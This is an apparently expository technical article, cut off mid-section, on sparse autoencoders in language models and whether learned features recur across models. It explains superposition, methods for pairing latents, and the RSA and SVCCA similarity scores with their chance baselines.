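# Shared sparse features across language models of different sizes and families

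## Sparse dictionaries and what it means for two models to share features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger one, using only a few active units at a time. Researchers use it mostly on language models, whose internal activity is a long list of numbers that nobody can read directly. After training, many of the units respond to something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script, strings of DNA letters, or the word "the" in a mathematics paper. Each unit is called a latent, the full set of latents is the autoencoder's dictionary, and the property of the text that a latent appears to represent is a feature.

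Researchers can use sparse dictionaries to ask whether separate language models have the same features, even when the models differ in size, design or training data. The hypothesis that they do is called universality. It covers several distinct claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

### Tokens, layers and superposition

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a common word, a fragment of a word or, in some scripts, a fragment of a single character. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. Within a layer, an attention block moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately through a row of neurons. After the last layer, the model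 converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

Interpreting a language model neuron by neuron mostly fails, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

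The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, so interference stays low. Large networks also have far more room than this example suggests, because although only *n* directions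 in *n* dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a colour example to show why rarity matters for reading features back out. It places red, green and blue at the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane and represents any mixture as the weighted sum of the three vectors. A dark red with one third of full red and nothing else then lands on the same point as a salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, so the colour cannot be recovered from the point alone. If at most two of the three primaries are ever present, each point corresponds to only one colour, but salmon and white, which need all three, can no longer be represented.

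Models are hard to compare both because of superposition and because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that, for representations of this kind, one could apply an invertible linear transformation to the vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model with identical behaviour but different coordinates. The seventh number in one model's residual stream therefore has no particular relation to the seventh number in another's, even where the two vectors have the same length.

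### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let **x** be the vector of *n* activity values that the language model produces at one token. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder turns it into *m* latent activations **f**, and the decoder turns those back into an estimate of **x**:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

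ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either off or has a positive activation. The vectors $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets. Each column of $W_d$ is a vector of length one, called the decoder direction of one latent. The rebuilt activity is $\mathbf{b}_d$ plus the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Usually *m* is several times larger than *n*, which fits the idea that the model has more features than dimensions.

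For a single activity vector the loss has two terms, and training adjusts the weights to minimise its average over a large set of such vectors:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes active latents by adding up their activations and multiplying the sum by the coefficient λ. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some later designs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations at each token. Neither term in the loss measures whether the latents are meaningful or depends on what the language model does with **x** afterwards.

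Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion vectors of MLP activity from their one-layer model, whereas most of the later cross-model work uses the residual stream. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron matches this latent. The neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

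### Feature splitting

The same 4,096-latent dictionary has several latents for Arabic script. The main one did not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic latent fired on exactly those instances. When the tokenizer splits a character into two tokens, a third latent fires on the first token and the main latent fires only on the second.

Clusters like this grow as the dictionary gets larger, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their clearest case is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 512 latents, the dictionary had one for base64. With 4,096, it had three: one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384, it had many more. Latents can also merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the splits don't form a neat tree.

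Splitting can also remove the general latent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. A related defect is feature absorption, in which the general latent remains but does not activate on cases that a narrower latent covers. The Arabic latent's failure to activate on "al-" fits that description.

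Larger dictionaries do more than draw finer distinctions, so one cannot match them to smaller ones just by grouping their latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones trained on the same model. Some of the added latents worsened the reconstruction because the smaller dictionary already covered their information. Others improved it because they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed entirely. Larger dictionaries also combine features. Given three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might use six latents, one for each colour and shape, while a large one might use nine, one for each combination, because a single "blue square" latent is sparser than "blue" and "square" together. When the same researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder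 directions of the first, a latent for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Any figure for the share of latents that two models have in common depends partly on the dictionaries. If two copies of the same model were given dictionaries of 512 and 16,384 latents, a one-to-one matching would pair the single base64 latent in the small dictionary with one of the many base64 latents in the large one and count the others as unshared, even though the models are identical.

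### Four claims under one word

To say that two models share a feature may mean, at the least, that each has a latent that fires on the same text. Bricken and colleagues tested this with a latent for Arabic script that they had found in one transformer. They trained a dictionary on a second transformer with the same design and training data but a different random starting point, then looked for the latent whose activations had the highest Pearson correlation with those of the original over about 41 million tokens. The best match also responded to Arabic script, with a correlation of 0.91. The test compares the latents' activations, not their directions, so it works even though each model's axes are arbitrary.

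A stronger claim is that the two latents have the same effect on predictions. In a one-layer model, a latent's logit weights approximate its effect. These are the amounts by which it raises or lowers each token's score. For the Arabic pair, the logit weights correlate at only 0.23. Both latents strongly raise the scores of Arabic tokens, but most of the vocabulary consists of other tokens, and the latents' small effects on those, which look like noise from superposition, dominate the correlation. In a more extreme case, two latents that fire on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations have activations that correlate at 0.98 but logit weights that correlate negatively, although both promote the full stop that comes next. Bricken and colleagues then weighted each latent's activations by its effect on the token that actually followed. They found that latents that fired together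 across the two models helped predict the same tokens, and on this basis they treat activation correlation as a good stand-in for both kinds of similarity. They limit that conclusion to one-layer models, which is right because later layers in a deeper model can transform a latent's contribution before it reaches the logits.

Two models can also share the geometric relations between their features. For example, the Arabic direction might lie close to the Hebrew direction and far from the DNA direction in both models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) propose that two dictionaries may contain different latents yet span similar spaces, so that a rotation or comparable transformation would align them. They illustrate this with a right triangle whose corners two people have labelled differently and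 listed in different orders. Once the corners are matched, the two descriptions give the same shape. They also cite earlier findings that latents for the months of the year form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Testing the hypothesis more widely requires pairing the latents and then scoring how well the two arrangements agree.

The most ambitious claim is that both models contain the same true features, which their latents approximate with varying accuracy. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of features which an autoencoder would return if its dictionary had no size limit, and that smaller dictionaries represent this set more coarsely. On that view, the Arabic latents in two models could differ in their boundaries and still derive from the same set. Leask and colleagues found more composite latents in the larger dictionaries they examined, which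 is evidence against reaching such a set simply by enlarging a dictionary. Their results leave open whether a canonical set exists. Lan and colleagues state that they do not measure true features.

There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three candidates: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, while conceding that it is slightly circular. It also makes recurrence across networks part of what a feature is, so adopting it answers part of the universality question by definition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also note recent work in which some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, and a list of separate latents may describe those features badly.

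### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished strong from weak universality in *A Toy Model of Universality*, and later work on dictionaries has adopted the distinction. Strong universality is the claim that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, where a circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation. Weak universality is the claim that common principles govern what models learn, but each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

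They tested the distinction on small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups, for example by adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours. A network can do this addition by turning each number into a rotation, composing the rotations and reading off the result. Rotations of one, two or three steps per hour all work. Other groups have their own sets of matrices that can be used in place of rotations. Across seven groups, two architectures and four random seeds for each, every network used this general method, but the matrices varied. When the researchers trained 50 networks on the group of all rearrangements of five objects, changing only the seed, both the choice of matrices and the number of different kinds varied. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, but added that there might still be a "periodic table" of universal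 features, with each network using its own selection of them.

For the Arabic example, strong universality would require both models to have the same features for Arabic script, with the same boundaries between them. Weak universality would allow one model to represent the script as a whole and the other to separate Arabic from Persian, as long as both tracked the script in similar ways. Lan and colleagues connect strong universality with true features and weak universality with similar feature spaces. The second connection is looser because the models in the group experiments shared an algorithm, and similar geometry between two dictionaries doesn't show that the models compute anything in the same way. In the group experiments, researchers also knew the complete list of possible features in advance from mathematics. No such list exists for language, so work on dictionaries can test the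 claims about firing, effects and geometry, but can address the claim about true features only indirectly.

### Why shared features would matter

Working out what a dictionary's latents respond to takes a great deal of labour, so one reason to care whether features recur across models is that labels from one model could be reused for another. So could probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activity, and steering vectors, which researchers add to the activity to change a model's behaviour. Reusing a label requires only a latent in the second model that fires on the same text. A probe or a steering vector is a direction, so moving it requires a map between the two models' activity spaces, and a map fitted on some features will carry others correctly only if the spaces have similar geometry. Steering also requires the direction to have the same effect in the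 second model. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, lessons from small models will apply to the large ones in use, and if it fails, researchers should put more effort into automated methods that work on the large models directly.

The other reason concerns whether features are real. A latent found in one dictionary might be an accident of one training run, and Bricken and colleagues regard finding it again in a second model as some evidence that it is not. But both models learned from the same text and both dictionaries came from the same procedure, and either could produce a match alone. As a control, they shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. It still contained many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", along with others that fired on subsets of recognisable contexts like computer code and made little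 sense. Matches between single-token latents may therefore reflect little more than the text. Matches in how latents affect predictions are harder to explain this way, because the autoencoder's training does not use that part of the model.

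## How features from two models are paired and scored

The latents of a dictionary come in no particular order, so comparing latents that have the same number in two dictionaries is meaningless. Because training starts from random values, the latent for Arabic script might be number 12 in one dictionary and number 30,000 in another, and some latents may have no counterpart.

Comparing the features' directions is also difficult. Within one model, researchers usually compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. This measure is meaningless between two models because their axes are arbitrary, and it often can't be calculated at all because the vectors have different numbers of dimensions. For example, the residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70m and 768 in Pythia-160m, two small open models from the research group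 EleutherAI. It has 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B.

Lan and colleagues address these obstacles one at a time. They first pair latents by when they fire, as Bricken and colleagues did, and then compare the arrangement of the paired directions using scores that rotation does not affect. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) follows the same two steps.

### Pairing latents by activation

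The procedure starts by running the same text through both models and recording how strongly every latent fires at every token. This gives one table per model, with a row for each token and a column for each latent. Write $a_{ti}$ for the activation of latent *i* in the first dictionary at token *t*, and $b_{tj}$ for latent *j* in the second. The activation correlation of the two latents is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_{ti} - \bar a_i)(b_{tj} - \bar b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{ti} - \bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_{tj} - \bar b_j)^2}}$$

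where the bars denote averages over all tokens. Each latent in the first dictionary takes as its partner the latent in the second with the highest correlation. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, the size that Lan and colleagues used for Pythia, require more than a billion correlations.

An invented example with six tokens shows the calculation. Latent A belongs to one model and latents P and Q to another.

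| Token | On | Friday | she | left | in | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| P | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A has a mean of 1 and P a mean of 2. The products of their deviations from those means add up to 18, and their squared deviations add up to 14 and 30, so their correlation is 18/√(14 × 30), or about 0.88. The correlation between A and Q is −0.46. A is therefore paired with P, although P also fires on the "in" before a month. The different scales of A and P don't affect the score, since doubling every activation of P would leave the correlation unchanged.

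Keeping only the tokens on which both latents fire, "Friday" and "May", would make A and P correlate perfectly and hide their disagreement over "in". *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several models, therefore keeps the positions where either model's activation is zero.

Rare latents can also correlate by chance. If two unrelated latents each fire only once in the sample, on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. Lan and colleagues paired their Pythia latents on 30,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of what Bricken and colleagues used. A latent that fires on 0.02% of tokens, as the one for PLOS ONE does, would fire about six times in 30,000. *SharedSAE* counts a match between separately trained dictionaries only if both latents fire at least ten times. Lan and colleagues repeated one Pythia comparison with 90,000 tokens and got similar scores, apart from an outlier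 at one layer.

Token-by-token correlation also requires both models to use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable" while another splits it into "unbel", "iev" and "able", the word fills two rows of one table and three of the other, and the rows don't correspond. Pythia and Gemma have different tokenizers, so this method cannot compare them without first aligning the text in some way. Lan and colleagues compare Pythia only with Pythia, Gemma with Gemma and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. They also tried pairing latents by meaning alone, which would avoid the restriction, but it worked for only some examples.

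Two latents' activations can correlate highly without their directions being similar. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove this for two dictionaries of one model, using a measure closely related to the Pearson correlation. Even when both dictionaries reconstruct the model's activity exactly, two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or always fire together and have perpendicular directions. They also show that if the layers that follow act linearly, the similarity of two latents' effects on the output equals their activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between their directions after those layers have transformed them. Latents that rarely fire together therefore cannot have closely similar effects, but latents that always fire together may still have different ones. Since pairing latents by activation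 does not guarantee that their geometry agrees, any such agreement is additional evidence.

### One partner or several

When each latent is matched to its best partner in the other dictionary, several latents can share the same partner. The result of this many-to-one matching depends on which dictionary the matching starts from. Several methods prevent sharing, and they can give different results. Suppose latents 1 and 2 in one dictionary correlate with latents X and Y in another as follows.

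| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Many-to-one matching pairs both latents with X. Greedy one-to-one matching, which Son and colleagues use, repeatedly takes the highest remaining correlation, so it pairs 1 with X and leaves 2 with Y at 0.1. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. It pairs 1 with Y and 2 with X, for a total of 1.6 instead of 1.0, but this breaks up the strongest pair, 1 and X. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best match, so it pairs 1 with X and leaves 2 and Y unmatched. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses this last rule because it is the most conservative. The paper applies it to cosine similarities, which is possible because removing weights from a model leaves its coordinates in place.

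The correlations average 0.85 under many-to-one matching and 0.8 under the one-to-one Hungarian algorithm. *SharedSAE* points out that a one-to-one assignment cannot score higher than unrestricted best matching, so averages from different matching rules are not comparable.

Lan and colleagues use a simpler procedure to get what they call one-to-one pairs. They start with many-to-one matches and remove the pairs that share a partner. This usually raises their geometric scores slightly, but for layer 2 of Pythia-70m against layer 3 of Pythia-160m it raises one score from 0.03 to 0.35. Shared partners distort any comparison of distances because two separate points in one model correspond to a single point in the other. Greedy matching avoids shared partners without discarding latents, but when the dictionaries are the same size it gives every latent a partner, including those with no real counterpart.

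None of the one-to-one rules can represent feature splitting. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport. They give each latent a weight proportional to its average squared activation, then divide the weights of one dictionary among the latents of the other to minimize the total weighted distance, where latents that fire together are close. Two dictionaries of a tiny model trained on children's stories each have a latent that fires most on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight goes to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The second latent therefore covers almost everything the first does, plus something else.

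The choice of rule can affect conclusions as well as individual pairs. Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether dictionaries of this model differ more on stories about families than on stories about animals. With energy-weighted transport, the difference was 15 times its standard error. With the Hungarian algorithm, it was 1.1 times its standard error, too small to distinguish from zero. They caution that the two methods estimate different quantities, because transport gives more weight to strongly active latents and the Hungarian algorithm counts every latent equally.

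### Scoring the arrangement with RSA

After pairing, the decoder directions of the *n* pairs of latents form two matrices, **X** and **Y**. Row *i* of **X** is the direction of a latent in the first model, and row *i* of **Y** is the direction of the paired latent in the second. The two matrices may have different numbers of columns.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances inside one model with distances inside the other. It first calculates the distance between every two directions in each matrix:

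$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad D_{ij}(Y) = \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert$$

The score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of $n(n-1)/2$ distances, which is the ordinary correlation of their ranks. It measures whether pairs of latents that are close together in one model are also close in the other.

For example, a model might have only two dimensions and four unit-length decoder directions, at 0° for Arabic script, 20° for Hebrew, 60° for Greek and 150° for DNA sequences. In a second model, the same directions are rotated by 90°, to 90°, 110°, 150° and 240°. Each feature's direction is then perpendicular to its counterpart in the other model, so all four true pairs have a cosine similarity of 0. Matching by cosine would instead pair the first model's DNA direction with the second model's Greek direction, because both lie at 150° and have a cosine similarity of 1.

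Distances avoid this problem, as the table shows. Its last three columns give the distance between the partners in the second model, once with the right pairing and twice with two partners swapped.

| Latents in the first model | Distance | Right pairing | Arabic and Hebrew swapped | Hebrew and DNA swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–Hebrew | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.93 |
| Hebrew–Greek | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
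| Arabic–Greek | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Greek–DNA | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.68 |
| Hebrew–DNA | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.93 | 1.81 |
| Arabic–DNA | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 0.35 |
| RSA | | 1.00 | 0.89 | −0.66 |

RSA is 1 with the correct pairing, despite the rotation, and averages exactly 0 over all 24 possible pairings. Swapping Hebrew and DNA, which are far apart, lowers it to −0.66. Swapping Arabic and Hebrew, which are neighbours, lowers it only to 0.89, even though half of the pairs are wrong. A pairing can therefore score high if it matches the broad topics but mismatches many individual latents.

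### Scoring the arrangement with SVCCA

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) asks whether linear transformations could bring the two sets of directions into line. After subtracting the average row from each matrix, it applies a singular value decomposition:

$$X = U_X S_X V_X^{\top}, \qquad Y = U_Y S_Y V_Y^{\top}$$

The columns of $U_X$ give the positions of the *n* latents along the main axes of variation in the first model, starting with the axis along which they vary most. SVCCA keeps the first *k* columns on each side and discards the rest as noise. It then looks for a weighted combination of the columns on one side and a combination on the other that correlate as strongly as possible across the *n* pairs. That correlation is $\rho_1$. The next pair of combinations, which must be uncorrelated with the first, gives $\rho_2$, and so on up to $\rho_k$. The score is the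 mean:

$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i$$

Papers define the canonical correlation score differently, so they need to state their definition alongside the number. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), for example, defines it as the sum of the squared correlations.

Once SVCCA's *k* axes are fixed, stretching or skewing the space along them does not change the score. RSA is stricter because it depends on distances, which stretching changes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most decoder directions are also nearly perpendicular, so most distances are close to √2 and small deviations determine their ranks. This probably helps explain why RSA scores for real models are far below SVCCA scores for the same pairs. The two scales are not interchangeable, and an RSA of 0.2 does not mean that a fifth of the features match.

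### How high chance scores can be

Unrelated data do not give an SVCCA of zero. There are *k*² correlations between the *k* columns kept on one side and the *k* kept on the other. Under a random pairing the square of each averages 1/(*n* − 1), so together they come to *k*²/(*n* − 1), and this total equals the sum of the squared canonical correlations. Dividing by *k* gives

$$\text{expected mean of } \rho^2 \text{ by chance} = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

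In the four-latent example, keeping both dimensions gives a chance value of 2/3. The right pairing has an SVCCA of 1, but random pairings also score high. With 10 dimensions, the chance value is 0.04 for 228 pairs and 0.43 for 24 pairs, which correspond to typical correlations of about 0.2 and 0.66. When the number of dimensions *k* reaches *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of pairs, even unrelated data score 1.

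Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive the same kind of baseline for comparing whole networks on shared inputs, where wider networks score higher by chance. Earlier work had used global measures and found convergence between image and language models. That convergence largely disappeared after they corrected for this chance effect and for reporting the best of many layer pairs, but agreement on which items are near neighbours remained.

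The effect appears in the baselines that Lan and colleagues report for small groups of latents. They collected paired latents whose strongest tokens belong to one topic, such as emotions, and shuffled the partners within the group 1,000 times. The table gives the average SVCCA after shuffling for layer 3 of Pythia-70m against layer 5 of Pythia-160m. It also gives the value expected from unrelated data if SVCCA keeps one dimension, which is about √(2/(π(*n* − 1))).

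| Topic | Pairs | Average after shuffling | Expected for *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Lan and colleagues do not state *k*. The close fit suggests that they used *k* = 1, since even *k* = 10 would have produced much higher averages. This evidence is indirect, but if *k* was 1, every SVCCA score in their study measures agreement along only a single axis in each model, rather than the alignment of two whole spaces.

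### What the random-pairing baseline can establish

A random-pairing baseline keeps the same latents, shuffles their partners many times and scores each shuffle. The *p*-value is roughly the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing. Gröger and colleagues count the real pairing among the results, so the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.01 with 100 shuffles and 0.09 with ten. Lan and colleagues mostly used 100 shuffles, but only ten to compare Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. In the four-latent example, only one of the 24 pairings reaches an RSA of 1, so a perfect match has a *p*-value of 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

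With thousands of pairs, even very weak relations become statistically significant. If *k* is 1 and there are 5,000 pairs, chance correlations average about 0.01, so a correlation of 0.05 would be more than three standard deviations from zero but explain only a quarter of one percent of the variation. Rejecting the hypothesis of no relation therefore shows little about how strongly two large dictionaries are related.

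Beating a random baseline does not establish how many latents match. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of removing a feature from an image model's dictionary carries over to its match in a dictionary trained from a different random seed. Of 512 properly matched pairs in each of three settings, 54 (11%), 230 (45%) and 356 (70%) passed. None of 4,608 randomly permuted pairs did, so all three settings clearly beat the random baseline, even though most matches failed in two of them.

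The same limit applies to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). It computes the highest correlation between two sets of sparse features over all possible reorderings of the latents, and strongly rejects the hypothesis that the sets are independent. Estimating the share of features that match requires a criterion for individual pairs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports the fraction of latents whose match exceeds a threshold, and repeats the count at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 because the fraction depends on the threshold chosen.

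A baseline can also rule out specific explanations, depending on what it shuffles. Shuffling partners across a whole dictionary breaks up pairs of month latents, so a pairing that sorted latents by topic would beat this baseline even if it matched them at random within each topic. Shuffling partners only among the emotion latents removes that advantage. Lan and colleagues ran this test and also compared the emotion latents with random groups of the same size. The comparison shows that the emotion latents have more in common across the models than an arbitrary group does, but only the shuffle tests the pairing within the topic.

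### Filtering the pairs

The scores also depend on which pairs researchers leave out. Lan and colleagues remove pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and pairs in which a latent has punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding among the five tokens that activate it most. They also require the two latents to share at least one of those top tokens. Removing many-to-one pairs as well typically leaves about 20% of the pairs. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m against layer 5 of Pythia-160m, the token filter leaves 8,170 of 32,768 pairs, and also removing many-to-one pairs leaves 4,796.

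There is a reasonable case for dropping punctuation latents, because they can be paired wrongly. By the middle layers, the activity at an exclamation mark also contains information about the words before it. A latent that fires on "!" after a name and one that fires on "!" after a verb for eating may represent people and food, yet their activations overlap at the same kind of token. Lan and colleagues tested the filter on two dictionaries of a one-layer model. Leaving out latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while leaving out latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the improvement does not come from having fewer pairs. The filter may have removed either bad pairings or features on which the dictionaries really differ.

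Son and colleagues found that filtering raised the highest average activation correlation for any pair of layers from 0.70 to 0.74 but lowered the weaker matches around it by 0.10 to 0.15. They conclude that the filter does not simply inflate the results. Features can also have correlated activations without having similar geometry. Lan and colleagues report sets of pairs with an average activation correlation of around 0.6 and an SVCCA of only 0.03.

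Requiring a shared top token is harder to justify than dropping punctuation, because sharing a top token is already a form of agreement between the models. The requirement favours latents for particular words, a kind that Bricken and colleagues also found in a transformer with shuffled weights. Two latents for a broader idea, such as irony, could represent the same thing without sharing a top token, especially in a sample of 30,000 tokens. The score therefore describes only the pairs that already agree on vocabulary and can't be extended to the other 80%.

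Shuffling the surviving pairs does not correct for this, since every shuffle uses latents that have already passed the filter. Gröger and colleagues recommend calibrating the whole procedure, including any selection step, against unrelated sets of data. Lan and colleagues do something close to this. They compare dictionaries of the trained Pythia-70m with dictionaries of a copy whose weights, apart from the token embeddings, are random. About 1% of the pairs remained after filtering, and their SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, so the filter does not by itself produce high scores. However, the small training budget complicates the comparison, because dictionaries trained with the same budget on ordinary Pythia models kept only 2 to 4% of their pairs, far fewer than the published dictionaries did.

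## Small models trained from different seeds or with different architectures

Two language models usually differ in several ways, so a mismatch between their latents could have many causes. A few studies use small models that differ in only one respect. Bricken and colleagues compared one-layer transformers with the same design and training text but different random seeds. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a transformer with a model that has no attention, using the same training text and tokenizer for both.

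### Two one-layer transformers

Bricken and colleagues trained both transformers with the same settings on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on the MLP activity of each, using different tokens for the two dictionaries. Besides the Arabic latent, they studied three others in detail, which also had close matches in the second model, with activation correlations of 0.92 for DNA sequences, 0.92 for Hebrew and 0.85 for base64. They had picked these four because they could use simple rules about characters to check what each one responds to, so they are not a fair sample of the latents.

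Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the neurons of the same two transformers. Superposition would explain the difference if both models represent similar features but distribute them over their neurons differently. But part of the gap may arise because each latent had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512, and the highest correlation among more candidates tends to be higher. Bricken and colleagues give no chance level for either median. They suggest that latents with poor matches reflect either different feature splitting in the two dictionaries or real differences between the models.

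In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. They found that 1 to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in another model, and most of these had a clear interpretation. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), applied the method at three points in the training of five GPT-2 Small models. To correct for chance, it also compared each neuron with random mixtures of the second model's neurons, which keep the layer's information but not its individual neurons. It counted a neuron as universal only if its correlation with a real neuron in the second model exceeded its correlation with the mixtures by more than 0.5.

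### Firing together and having the same effect

The Arabic pair has an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of 0.23. Bricken and colleagues found similar gaps throughout the dictionary and attributed them to interference, the small, noisy effects that a latent has on unrelated tokens. Training does little to remove such an effect if other parts of the network already make the token very unlikely.

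A rough calculation shows how much this noise can hide. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each latent's logit weights are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, except on *k* tokens that both latents raise by 10. The expected correlation is then about

$$\frac{100k}{50{,}000 + 100k}$$

With 150 shared tokens, the expected correlation is 0.23, the value for the Arabic pair. With one shared token, it is 0.002, which is smaller than the random variation from noise, so the measured correlation could easily be negative. The PLOS ONE latents, whose logit weights correlate negatively, are close to the one-token case, since the full stop is the only token that both strongly promote.

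The most direct remedy would be to remove each latent in turn and record how the model's predictions change on every token, but this is expensive. The weighting that Bricken and colleagues used is a cheaper approximation. Let $f_i(t_j)$ be the activation of latent *i* at token $t_j$, and let $v_{i,t_{j+1}}$ be its logit weight for the token that comes next in the text. The latent's attribution at that position is

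$$f_i(t_j)\,v_{i,t_{j+1}}$$

They calculate this for two latents at a random sample of positions and correlate the results. For the PLOS ONE pair, the next token is nearly always a full stop, so interference on other tokens barely affects the correlation.

Two latents that always fire together can still have uncorrelated attributions, if their effects on the next token are unrelated and average zero. The finding that attribution similarity closely follows activation similarity is therefore evidence that latents which fire together also help to predict the same tokens. However, attribution similarity ignores a latent's effect on tokens that never follow it, so it would not show whether one latent of a pair also promoted a plausible but wrong word.

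How to count such effects depends partly on the definition. Suvorikova and colleagues proved their formula for two dictionaries of one model, but the algebra also works for two one-layer models with the same vocabulary. Multiplying the Arabic pair's activation and logit-weight correlations gives an overall effect similarity of roughly 0.2. Under a measure that weights every token equally, the pair would count as mostly different, although both latents detect Arabic and predict more of it.

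### What Mamba does differently

In a transformer, attention lets each token draw directly on every earlier token. Mamba belongs to a class called state-space models, which instead compress everything earlier into a state of fixed size. A Mamba block first applies a short convolution, which mixes the input at the current token with the inputs at the few tokens just before it. It then uses the result, $c_i$, to update the state:

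$$h_i = F_a(c_i)\,h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

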